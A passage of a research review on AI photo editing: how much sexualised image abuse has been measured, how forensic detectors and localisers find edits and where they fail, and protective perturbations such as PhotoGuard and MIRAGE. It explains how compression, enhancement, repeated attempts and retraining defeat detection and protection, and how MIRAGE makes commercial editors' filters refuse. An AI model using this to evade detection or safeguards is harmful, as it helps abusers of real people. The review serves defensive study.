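| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
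| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

*The New York Times* applied its percentage to all 4.4 million images and estimated 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, estimated just over three million, but its count included men and children, and its definition covered swimwear as well as sexual poses. The center also estimated that Grok had made 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this figure on 101 images in its sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

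These figures count pictures rather than victims. One person may appear in many pictures, and some pictures may show nobody real. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the center didn't look at the users' requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with images that Grok made from text alone. *The New York Times* classified the finished pictures, so its count has the same weakness. Some of the altered photographs may also have been the users' own.

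Bouchaud offers some evidence on consent from a separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of these, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies, someone else had written the original post. However, the sample included every kind of request, and only about a quarter of the posts clearly asked for an image.

Other estimates vary more widely. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised (TechSpot, 2026). Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, whereas the *New York Times* total works out at about 139 a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative. It covered only the images the company was monitoring on the day the surge began, and it excluded sexualised images that didn't appear to be non-consensual.

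Even the lower of the two large totals, the 1.8 million images Grok posted in nine days, is far larger than earlier collections. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

None of these counts shows what kind of model was used. Ding and colleagues list xAI's Aurora among the closed models that people can use for this abuse, and xAI has described Aurora as autoregressive. The largest measured episode of sexual image editing may therefore not have involved a diffusion model.

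### Downloadable likenesses

The link to diffusion models is much clearer for downloadable likenesses. Users can train an open model further on photographs of one person so that it can produce new pictures of them. They usually do this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. For a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 table of numbers, LoRA might add the product of a 1,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 1,000 table, which takes 16,000 new numbers instead of a million. The resulting file is small enough to share easily, and Hawkins and colleagues found that it can be made from as few as 20 photographs.

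By December 2024, researchers had found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. These had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Uploaders used the tag loosely, since at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models from Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers read the names and descriptions and identified 2,083 models made to depict a particular person. Of these, 96% depicted women.

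Not all of these models are for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of images, because some people never use a model they download, while others may make thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images with the models, for ethical reasons.

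The models have also proved hard to remove. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an online group whose members reuploaded models to Hugging Face after Civitai took them down.

### Which models do abusers use?

Only one of these studies traced finished sexual pictures to the models that made them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting posts from a message board where anonymous users ask for sexual images of real people and others make them. They identified 24,105 items:

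- 13,539 fully generated images
- 8,203 videos
- 2,363 photographs in which software had altered only part of the picture, usually the clothes

The researchers ran the fully generated images through a commercial detector that also estimates which model made each one. It attributed 42.4% to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to FLUX. These attributions are uncertain, but they are consistent with the models that the board's users share. Among the 4,216 downloadable models that Cui and colleagues found through links on the board, the most common bases were a version of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

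The same detector tended to classify the partly altered photographs as real because most of each picture was genuine, and the researchers didn't try to identify the models used. They found these photographs with a second detector, trained on only 206 images, so the count of 2,363, about a tenth of the collection, is uncertain. The study therefore has the least evidence about the models used for local editing, the form of abuse closest to photo restoration.

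Cui and colleagues also report that 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, against 4.7% in earlier research, and conclude that abusers have shifted towards targeting ordinary people. Some of that difference must come from where the researchers looked, because the earlier research covered sites such as a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, while the message board accepted requests for anyone. We therefore can't tell from these two figures how fast the change happened, or how much of it is real. But ordinary people were also the large majority in the Hugging Face requests and probably in Grok's images, where Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6%.

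One reason may be that image-editing tools now need much less material. A likeness model takes about 20 clear photographs, which are easier to find of an actor than of a classmate, while an image-editing tool needs only one. Cui and colleagues also saw that pictures of victims who aren't famous rarely left the discussion where they first appeared, so these victims may never find out.

### News pictures, fraud and science

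The studies above counted sexual images and didn't measure how often people alter news photographs, insurance evidence or scientific images. Bouchaud comes closest to measuring this for news. He found more than 350 public figures in Grok's pictures, about a third of them political, along with Nazi and Islamic State propaganda. But a picture of a politician may be an obvious joke, and he didn't measure how many of these images viewers took for news photographs.

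The Minneapolis pictures misled people, with serious consequences for two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. The police photographs from Auckland, Maine and Vancouver are three more cases, all from staff who apparently meant no deception. Cases like these show that an altered picture can mislead the public or damage evidence. They don't show how often this happens, and journalists are more likely to report the cases that somebody noticed.

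Insurance and refund fraud would use the same kind of edit as the false street sign. A claimant could add a dent to a photo of a car door, or a crack to a photo of a new plate, and leave the rest of the image genuine. A researcher could remove an inconvenient band or copy a cell in a laboratory image. The figures above don't cover such edits, so they don't indicate how common this kind of fraud is.

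Sexual images are also easier to count than faked insurance photographs. Grok posted its pictures in public, and a program can search millions of them for bare skin. A claim photograph normally goes only to the insurer, and a fake dent looks like a real one. To measure this fraud, an insurer would need a sample of claims it had checked in some other way, such as by inspecting the cars. An ordinary AI-image detector could miss many of the fakes, for the same reason that it missed altered clothes on the message board.

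## Can people and detectors spot a locally altered photograph?

A fraudulent insurance photograph might show a real car with a fake dent covering 4% of the picture. Detectors built for fully generated images check the whole frame for signs of AI, but a camera recorded 96% of this picture. If a detector averaged its evidence over all the pixels, the dent's signal would be one twenty-fifth as strong as that of a fully generated picture. Many detectors also shrink each image before analyzing it. On a 224 × 224 grid, a square dent of this size would be about 45 pixels wide and would have lost most of its fine texture.

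### The traces that editing leaves

Most detectors rely on accidental traces rather than deliberate marks such as watermarks or provenance records. Some are easiest to see in an image's frequencies, which describe it as a sum of coarse and fine waves. A generator that enlarges a small grid into a full picture repeats the same operation at regular intervals, which can leave a faint grid pattern. The generator may also produce too little of the finest detail.

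Camera sensors leave a trace in photographs because their pixels differ slightly in sensitivity. In the same light, one pixel might read 101 where its neighbour reads 100. This pattern stays the same from photograph to photograph, so an analyst can check whether part of a picture lacks it. Random noise adds further small differences between neighbouring pixels. A diffusion model generates pixels without a sensor, so an area it has edited lacks the camera's pattern and usually has the wrong amount of noise.

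Other detectors use a neural network that learns which traces to look for. A developer takes a large vision network that has already learned general visual features and trains it to separate real pictures from generated ones. This often works well, but it is hard to tell what the network has learned. For example, real photographs are usually JPEG files and generated pictures are often PNG files, so a network can score well by learning to tell the file formats apart. To rule this out, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, saved every picture in their tests through the same JPEG process.

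A detector can also use a diffusion model to re-create the picture and measure the error. A generated picture should change little, because a similar model made it, whereas a real photograph has details the model reproduces less well. This method has not worked well for edited photographs. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested one such detector, DIRE, which had been trained on images from a different generator. Its average AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one.

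### The autoencoder's trace

Nebioglu and colleagues studied which of these traces detectors respond to in practice. They used 30,000 photographs, each paired with a version edited by one of three latent diffusion models. About half of the edits covered less than 5% of the picture.

In latent diffusion, the decoder redraws the whole image, including areas that nobody edited, from a compressed code too small to hold random camera noise. For example, noise might give a pixel on a plain wall a value of 118, 121 or 124. A decoder trained to minimise squared error will draw something close to 121 every time. The redrawn wall looks the same to most people, but it is slightly smoother than the original.

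To trace the source of this change, Nebioglu and colleagues compared the frequencies in the unedited background before and after inpainting. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder, without any editing or diffusion, reproduced 97.3% of the background shift. Adding the denoising network reproduced another 1.6%.

Researchers tested how a detector called Corvi2023 responds to each part of an edited picture. It flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake and 89% of inpainted ones. It also flagged 91% of real photographs that had only been passed through the autoencoder, which contained no generated content. In another test, the researchers restored the real content in the edited area but kept the background as redrawn by the autoencoder, and the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. Corvi2023 was therefore responding almost entirely to the background. Other detectors flagged between 61% and 94%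 of the autoencoder-only photographs, so they rely on this trace to different degrees.

The accuracy of two commercial detection services falls from above 90% to about 55% when the trace is absent, as it is in the output of some ordinary editing tools. Retraining helps only a little. When Nebioglu and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of edits with and without the trace, its accuracy on edits without the trace rose from 57% to 68%.

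An honest photographer who cleans up a genuine photograph with a latent diffusion tool may give it the same trace, and a detector could then flag it even though nothing in the scene has changed. Mareen and colleagues cite research in which such generative processing made detectors flag authentic images.

Newer models may leave a fainter trace. FLUX.1 stores 16 numbers for each position in the compressed grid, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 stores four, so FLUX.1's decoder can redraw the background more accurately. The Corvi2023 detector was 95% accurate on edits by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 88% accurate on edits by FLUX.1.

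### Detecting an edit and locating it

An insurer may know that a photograph of a car contains AI edits without knowing whether those edits added a dent or removed a passer-by. Programs called localisers are designed to show this by marking the altered pixels.

Researchers usually score localisers, the programs that mark which part of a photograph was edited, by how well the marked area overlaps the real edit. If an edit covers 100 pixels and the program marks 100 pixels, 50 of them correctly, the two areas together cover 150 pixels. Their intersection over union, or IoU, is therefore 50/150, or 0.33. F1 divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 100/200, or 0.5. Both scores run from 0 to 1, but F1 is higher than IoU for any partial overlap.

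Mareen and colleagues made 271,788 altered images from 3,124 photographs, using Stable Diffusion, Adobe Firefly and FLUX.1. They distinguished spliced edits, which keep the original photograph outside the mask, from fully regenerated ones, in which the model redrew the whole picture. The table shows the average F1 of three localisers.

| Localiser | Spliced | Regenerated | Regenerated, after retraining |
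|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | not retrained |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

In a spliced picture, the edited area and its surroundings were captured or processed differently. CAT-Net uses differences in JPEG compression to locate the edit, and TruFor uses differences in camera noise, among other signs. When a diffusion model adds a dent to a photo of a car door and its decoder redraws the whole picture, the dent and the door get much the same texture, so such tools have little contrast to detect.

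Detectors that give one verdict for the whole image do better on regenerated pictures. Mareen and colleagues tested 17 of them, and 11 had an AUC above 0.8 on edits by at least one of two Stable Diffusion models. Only four of those 11 stayed above 0.8 on every version of FLUX.1. The researchers say such detectors consistently fail to catch spliced edits, but they didn't report results for those edits. Someone checking photographs needs both types of program because each misses much of what the other finds.

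When Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor only on pictures in which the edit replaced an object, it learned to detect objects. In one test photograph, the edit had changed part of a sign in the background, but the program marked an unaltered tennis racket in the foreground. In court or in an insurance dispute, such a mistake could be worse than no mark at all. On regenerated edits by Stable Diffusion 2, this version scored 0.50 when the edit covered an object and 0.23 when it covered a random rectangle. Adding random rectangles to the training set raised the second score to 0.39.

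The localisers also performed poorly on edits by models not used to make their training data. A version of TruFor retrained only on edits by Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.66 on new object edits by that model, but no more than 0.19 on those by FLUX.1.

#### Editors that use no mask

To locate edits made by instruction-based editors, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, built FLAME, which starts by measuring how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours:

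L(p) = average over neighbours q of tanh(‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / τ²)

Here I(p) is the colour of pixel p, and τ sets the sensitivity. The tanh function leaves small values almost unchanged and caps large ones at 1. Suppose τ = 5 and the photograph shows a plain grey wall. If camera noise makes neighbouring pixels differ by 2, the formula gives about 0.16. If a generated patch is smoother and its pixels differ by only 0.5, it gives 0.01. The cap keeps sharp edges from hiding these small differences. An edge with a difference of 100 counts about six times as much as the noise, instead of 2,500 times.

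Real photographs have smooth areas too, such as clear skies, so low values alone don't prove that an area was altered. FLAME passes its map to a second network that recognises objects and their outlines, which helps it rule out naturally smooth areas.

On edits by Nano Banana, Google's instruction-based editor, TruFor was right 49% of the time about whether a picture had been edited, no better than guessing, and its IoU was 0.07. FLAME reached 72% and 0.22. That IoU is still poor, because if FLAME marked an area of the right size, only about a third of it would fall on the edit. After further training on 500 pictures from a different editor, FLAME improved to 81% and 0.39 on Nano Banana's edits, so the training partly carried over.

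### How much of the picture changed

*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested how well detectors trained only on wholly generated images spot local edits. The study used three vision networks and about 337,000 altered pictures. The detectors performed near chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and much better when it covered more than 20%. The strongest, based on DINOv3, needed the edit to cover about 65% of the picture to do as well as it did on wholly generated images.

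That is fairly good transfer for medium and large edits, but the averages depend heavily on the edits in the test. DINOv3's AUC was 0.86 on one collection with many large edits and 0.52 on TGIF2, where most edits are small. The table shows its results by editing model.

| Editing model | Average area edited | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa | 56.4% | 0.88 |
| MAT | 56.4% | 0.89 |
| BrushNet | 56.4% | 0.89 |
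| PowerPaint | 56.4% | 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1, three versions | 5.5% | 0.41–0.45 |

Pandolfini and colleagues attribute the low scores for Firefly and FLUX.1 partly to the quality of their output. But these models also made the smallest edits, so the table can't separate the effect of quality from that of edit size. The first four rows are a fairer comparison because their edits were the same size. Edits by the diffusion models BrushNet and PowerPaint were about as easy to detect as those by LaMa and MAT, which are not diffusion models, so diffusion does not seem to make large edits harder to detect.

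DINOv3's performance also varied with the type of edit, with an AUC of 0.71 for edits confined to a mask and 0.60 for regenerated pictures. The regenerated group included many small edits by FLUX.1, which helps explain why this looks like the reverse of what Mareen and colleagues found. DINOv3 scored 0.95 and 0.91 on pictures regenerated by the two Stable Diffusion models. Several detectors in Mareen and colleagues' test scored above 0.8 on pictures regenerated by FLUX.1, so even small edits by that model can leave measurable traces.

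B-Free, one of the best detectors in Nebioglu and colleagues' tests, flagged 95% of edits that covered less than 5% of the picture when the autoencoder's trace was present. It could do so because the trace covers the whole image, however small the edit is. The size of the edit matters far more when a detector has only the generated pixels to go on. A high score on small edits may therefore be poor evidence that a detector can recognise a false dent.

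### Compression and enhancement

Websites and messaging apps often compress photographs before anyone checks them, and compression removes some of the fine detail that detectors use.

The detector PatchCraft had an AUC of 0.98 on uncompressed pictures regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2, but this fell to 0.66 at a JPEG quality of 80, a common setting. DINOv3's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, because Pandolfini and colleagues had included repeatedly compressed pictures in its training. PatchCraft also had the best average in Mareen and colleagues' test, 0.95, but it might score lower on pictures that have been uploaded to a website.

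Compression also affects FLAME, since its map depends on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. On the MagicBrush set of edits, moderate JPEG compression halved its IoU, from 0.54 to 0.27. Adding noise instead lowered it to 0.22, because noise across the whole picture hides the difference between real and generated areas.

AI enhancement can damage the evidence of an edit more than compression does, because it redraws fine detail everywhere. Mareen and colleagues found that enhancing spliced pictures cut CAT-Net's F1 from 0.87 to about 0.07, whereas ordinary resizing left it above 0.7. A newspaper that sharpens a reader's photograph before checking it could accidentally destroy that evidence, so checkers should keep and test the file they received.

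### How well do people do?

Nebioglu and colleagues also showed pictures to 153 people from ten countries. Each person saw 20, one at a time and without a time limit, and judged whether each was real or AI-edited. They correctly judged 71.6% of the real pictures, 63.8% of the inpainted ones, and 56.2% of the inpainted ones without the autoencoder's trace.

Participants did better than the researchers suggest when they describe 56.2% as close to guessing. They called 28.4% of the real pictures edited, and about twice that share of the edited ones. If they had been guessing, the two shares would have been equal. With real and edited pictures weighted equally, their accuracy was about 68% with the trace and 64% without it.

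The trace helped mainly with faces. In face pictures where the edit lay away from the face, people detected 70.6% of edits with the trace and 55.1% without it. For indoor scenes without people, the figures were almost the same, 57.9% and 57.3%. The decoder had slightly distorted faces that nobody meant to change, and some viewers seem to have recognized edited pictures from those distortions rather than from the edit itself.

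A second study, *SAGI* (Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025), compared people with detectors. In it, 42 people judged 1,000 images, half of them real. A vision-language model had already compared each edited image with its original twice, in opposite orders. An edit counted as convincing if the model preferred it at least once or called the two equally realistic both times. People caught 73.7% of the unconvincing edits and 35.2% of the convincing ones.

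*A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark* (Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compares these results with those of detectors. The table shows the percentage of edits caught, with the IoU for locating them in brackets.

| | Convincing edits | Unconvincing edits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35% (0.13) | 74% (0.40) |
| TruFor, as released | 35% (0.35) | 22% (0.27) |
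| TruFor, retrained | 99% (0.87) | 100% (0.89) |

People's overall accuracy was about 67%, which implies that they were right about roughly 80% of the real pictures. They therefore flagged about 20% of real pictures and 35% of convincing edits, so they were only slightly better than a coin toss at telling the two apart.

The detector TruFor did no better than people on the convincing edits until Giakoumoglou and colleagues retrained it on their own collection. Before retraining, it also caught fewer of the edits that people found easy than of those they found hard. A person notices a rabbit inside a laptop, but TruFor measures noise and texture, which may look normal even in a nonsensical scene.

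The retrained program's near-perfect scores are for edits made with the same tools as those in its training data. Its accuracy was still 93% on photographs from a new source, with editing requests written by a different language model, but the editing tools were the same. Mareen and colleagues' results suggest that a new editing model would be a harder test. The IoU figures for people are only roughly comparable, because participants drew boxes around suspicious areas instead of marking individual pixels.

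### How much does a warning mean?

A detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a program that flagged every photograph would catch every edit. CAT-Net, as retrained by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, came close to flagging everything. It caught 99.9% of the edited pictures, but its accuracy was only 53% on photographs from a new source, which included real ones.

When edits are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 (1%) have been deceptively edited. A detector that catches 90% of these will flag 90 and miss ten. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, it will produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flagged photographs, or about 15%, will have been deceptively edited.

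The same detector is more useful on photographs that are already suspect. If an insurer tests only claims with other warning signs, and 20% of those photographs have false edits, about 82% of the flags will be correct. Reducing false alarms also helps. If only 1% of photographs have false edits, as in the original example, but the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, about 65% of the flags will be correct.

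A clear result is also weaker evidence than it may seem. In the first example, it lowers the chance of an edit from 1% to about 0.1%. But a detector tested on large edits may catch far fewer than 90% of small dents. If it caught only half, a clear result would lower the chance only to about 0.5%.

The insurer could ask a person to review the 585 flagged photographs. If reviewers performed like the participants in Nebioglu and colleagues' study, they would confirm about 57 of the 90 edited photographs and wrongly confirm about 141 of the 495 from honest customers. The share of correct flags would rise from 15% to 29%. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. But both people and detectors respond to the autoencoder's trace, so both might wrongly flag a photograph that an honest customer's phone app had redrawn. Inspecting the car would give the insurer evidence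 that doesn't depend on the photograph.

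## Can a signal placed in an image prevent or reveal editing?

Detectors look for traces that editing leaves by accident, but a photographer, camera maker or AI company can also add a signal to a picture on purpose. A protective perturbation is a faint change to a photograph, meant to make AI editing tools fail on it. Watermarks and provenance records can help a viewer find out where a picture came from and whether it has changed, but they don't prevent editing.

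### PhotoGuard

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, an early protective perturbation. It exploits the fact that neural networks can respond strongly to tiny changes in a picture if the changes all push the output in the same direction. Suppose one number in a network's code for an image is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel gets lighter or darker at random by 16 of the 255 brightness levels, the changes mostly cancel out and the sum shifts by about 16. If each pixel instead changes by the same amount in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 1,600, though the two altered pictures would look about equally grainy.

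The simpler version of PhotoGuard targets the encoder of a latent diffusion model. It looks for the change δ to a photograph x that makes this distance as small as possible:

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with every value in δ between −16/255 and +16/255

E is the encoder, and z_target is the code of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey one. The bound means that a pixel with a brightness of 100 can change to anything from 84 to 116. The software calculates how each pixel affects the distance, moves every pixel two levels in the direction that reduces that distance, and limits each pixel's total change to 16. It repeats this 200 times. The photograph looks almost the same to a person, but its code is now close to that of a grey rectangle.

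An editor that starts from this code has lost most of the photograph but still has the written request. In one example, Salman and colleagues asked for a picture of two men watching tennis to become a wedding photo. The editor still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. A stronger version of PhotoGuard therefore targets the finished picture:

‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

Here f is the whole editing process, including the request, and x_target is again something like a grey image. Backpropagating through every denoising step needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has, so the researchers used only a few steps, which were enough to make the wedding suits disappear.

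They tested both versions on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing each edit of a protected photograph with the same edit of the original. The PSNR between the two, which is lower when they differ more, was 19.2 dB when the photograph had only random noise of the same strength, 14.9 dB with the encoder version and 13.6 dB with the stronger version. The stronger version also made the edits match the written request less closely.

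The test was small, and its design favoured PhotoGuard. For each photograph, the researchers searched for a random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) that gave a realistic edit without protection, then used the same seed on the protected copy. Because they had chosen the seed for its realistic result, any disturbance large enough to produce a different picture would tend to make the edit less realistic.

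### Unknown masks and repeated attempts

PhotoGuard was also slow. It took 19 minutes and 25 gigabytes of graphics memory per picture, according to *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (Son, Lee and Woo, 2024). The paper's method, DDD, takes under six minutes and has no grey target. It works on the hidden states, the intermediate values inside the denoising network, at an early stage when the picture's layout is forming. The software finds a text code that suits the photograph and averages the hidden states over many random starts to get a point that represents the photograph's content. It then adjusts the pixels to push the hidden states as far from that point as possible.

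Son and colleagues tested DDD on 381 pairs of images and prompts, using two versions of Stable Diffusion's inpainting model. In a survey of 31 people, about 92% found that edits of PhotoGuard-protected images matched the request better than edits of DDD-protected ones, so DDD had disrupted the editing more. An automatic measure of how well a picture matches its text was less encouraging, with scores of 0.258 for edits of unprotected images, 0.244 with DDD and 0.278 with PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard had apparently made the editor follow the request more closely. When Son and colleagues made the perturbations for one model and tested them on the other, DDD had the same problem, scoring 0.274 against 0.260 for unprotected images.

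The person defending a photograph can't know which area an abuser will mask. One common kind of fake keeps the face and redraws everything else, so only the perturbation on the face reaches the model. In *DiffusionGuard*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) noticed that inpainting models reproduce the fine details of a kept face in the first denoising step, whereas ordinary diffusion models start with coarse shapes. DiffusionGuard therefore optimizes the perturbation to make the first noise prediction as large as possible, which takes only one pass through the network per update. It also randomly varies the outline of the protected area so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact mask.

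The test had 42 images, each with five masks and ten requests, for 2,100 edits. DiffusionGuard and PhotoGuard had access to one of the five masks while making the perturbation. The table shows how closely the change in the picture matched the change in the text, so lower scores mean better protection.

| | Known mask | Four unknown masks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 24.4 | 24.3 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.2 | 23.3 |
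| DiffusionGuard | 19.0 | 21.8 |

With an unfamiliar mask, PhotoGuard lost about two thirds of its effect and DiffusionGuard lost just over half. When people compared the two methods on unfamiliar masks, they judged DiffusionGuard's protection stronger in 39% of cases and PhotoGuard's in 22%, and called the rest a tie.

An abuser who dislikes one result can also try again with new starting noise. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed *Anti-Inpainting* to counter this. While making a perturbation, it enlarges and shrinks the mask, samples many starting noises, and concentrates on those where the protection is still weak. On the same 42 images with unknown masks, a face-recognition score of how much of the person's identity survived was 0.49 with Anti-Inpainting, 0.57 with DiffusionGuard and 0.67 with PhotoGuard.

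Guo and colleagues then made five attempts at each edit and kept the most successful. The scores rose to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.88, so repeated attempts restored much of the face and eliminated Anti-Inpainting's lead on this measure. On a second set of 100 celebrity portraits, with 20 attempts each, Anti-Inpainting's score fell from 0.74 to 0.48. This drop is hard to explain, since choosing the best of 20 fakes shouldn't make the face less recognisable, and it makes the whole comparison less certain.

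### Blocking only harmful edits

These methods aim to spoil every edit, including ones the owner of the photograph might want. Shen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *TarPro*, tried to block only sexual and violent edits. They rely on the fact that a harmful request often consists of a harmless one with something added. If g is the editor, x the original and x̃ the protected copy, TarPro trains a network to produce perturbations that minimise

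‖g(x̃, harmful) − g(x, harmless)‖² + 0.1 · ‖g(x̃, harmless) − g(x, harmless)‖²

The first term favors edits that carry out only the harmless part of a harmful request, and the second favors edits that handle harmless requests as if the photograph were unprotected.

Shen and colleagues tested TarPro on synthetic portraits with three instruction-based editors, and used an automatic filter to count harmful results.

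| Editor | No protection | PhotoGuard | TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49% | 34% | 10% |
| MagicBrush | 51% | 48% | 9% |
| HQ-Edit | 47% | 85% | 11% |

With HQ-Edit, PhotoGuard's perturbation made harmful results much more common. TarPro did far better, though it preserved harmless edits less well with HQ-Edit than with InstructPix2Pix. The PSNR between harmless edits of protected and unprotected portraits was 26.7 dB with InstructPix2Pix and 15.8 dB with HQ-Edit. The lower figure means a typical difference of 0.16 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see.

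A failure rate of one in ten is also high when the abuser can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one harmful picture. Attempts on the same photograph aren't independent, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

### Do perturbations work on other editors?

Most of these results come from the methods' inventors. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) independently tested PhotoGuard and two methods for protecting artworks, Mist and Glaze, in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit whole images, without a mask. Some requests stayed close to a photograph's caption, for example turning a girl in a pink dress into a boy in a blue shirt, and others described a completely different scene.

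Between 54% and 68% of the photographs protected by PhotoGuard gave edits that matched the text at least as well as edits of the unprotected originals, depending on the request and the scoring method. When the request was to change a photograph's style, the share was 68% or 78%. Tang and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model treats the perturbation as noise and uses the text to decide what to replace it with. The scores for DDD's 381 pairs show a similar pattern.

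In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) measured how much of the original picture survives an edit. They used InstructPix2Pix to edit protected and unprotected pictures of faces, artworks and objects. After one edit, the average similarity to the original was 0.73 for unprotected pictures, 0.45 for those protected by PhotoGuard and 0.27 for those protected by AdvDM, another early method. The gap persisted through chains of four edits, including chains that mixed AI editing with ordinary steps such as compression. However, a method's score after one edit explained only about 16% of the variation in how well it performed over a whole chain.

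Both findings can be true, because an edited picture can match the request closely while losing much of the original. Losing the original would protect someone whose face an abuser wanted to put in a false scene, if the face was among the parts lost. It would do little to stop someone who wanted a convincing picture of a flood and didn't care which street it showed.

InstructPix2Pix is also easy to disrupt because it derives from Stable Diffusion, the family of models that most of these methods are designed to disrupt. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard and later variants on commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Outsiders cannot calculate how each pixel affects these editors' output, so the researchers made the perturbations on an open FLUX model and hoped they would also work on the commercial editors. The table shows the percentage of 148 pictures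 on which the protection worked.

| Method | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 7.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| BlurGuard | 9.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| TDAE | 14.2 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| MIRAGE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |

For every method except MIRAGE, an AI judge decided whether the edits had failed. Editors sometimes fail on unprotected pictures too, so even the small percentages for the older methods may overstate how well they work.

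MIRAGE, the researchers' own method, targets the content filters of commercial editing services rather than the image generator. These services check uploads for prohibited content before editing them. MIRAGE changes the photograph so that the filters mistake it for sexually explicit material, and the service then refuses every request to edit it. The person protecting the photograph doesn't need to know the abuser's mask or prompt, or how the generator works.

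MIRAGE depends on filters that the companies can change at any time. Nasery and colleagues saw its success rate on Grok vary considerably within June 2026. The perturbation can also be visible at the strength used in the table. At a quarter of that strength, in a test on 48 photographs of people, it worked on 50% with GPT-Image and 17% with Gemini. A social network with a similar filter might block the photograph or penalise its owner, but the tests didn't cover this. MIRAGE largely fails against an editor running on the abuser's computer, because there may be no filter to trigger.

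### Old photographs and future editors

A perturbation protects only the copies of an image that contain it. People can replace the photographs on their own profiles with protected versions, but not the copies that others have already saved. This may be the most serious limitation for a person with years of pictures online, and a better perturbation would not solve it.

Salman and colleagues acknowledged that reprocessing a protected picture can also weaken the signal, but said that researchers already knew how to make perturbations more robust. However, *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that while a larger perturbation survives JPEG compression better, it makes the picture noisier.

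A perturbation added to a photograph today also has to work on editors released later. Salman and colleagues conceded that no perturbation would carry over perfectly. They proposed that AI companies offer a protection service and train each new model to fail on photographs protected for earlier ones. The companies control the models, so in principle they could guarantee this.

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, tested a version of this proposal for models that anyone can download. They retrained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to turn photographs protected with Mist into high-contrast patterns. They then retrained the modified model, as an abuser might, to undo the protection. They used LPIPS to measure how much edits of protected photographs differed from edits of unprotected ones. The score rose from 0.225 with the original model to 0.751 with the modified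 one, but fell below 0.225 after one round of the simulated abuser's retraining.

A second version was trained against simulated attacks. Its score was still 0.622 after 20 rounds, although a repeat of the experiment ended at 0.495. This resistance reduced the model's accuracy in reproducing ordinary photographs from 30.9 to 25.7 dB for all users. Kang and colleagues call the result "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The protection also depends on the company never having released an unprotected copy of the same model.

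A protective perturbation may still be worth adding to a new photograph when doing so takes little effort, because some abusers will use an old editor and give up after one try. But it isn't reliable enough to justify posting a picture that would otherwise have stayed private.

### How watermarks work

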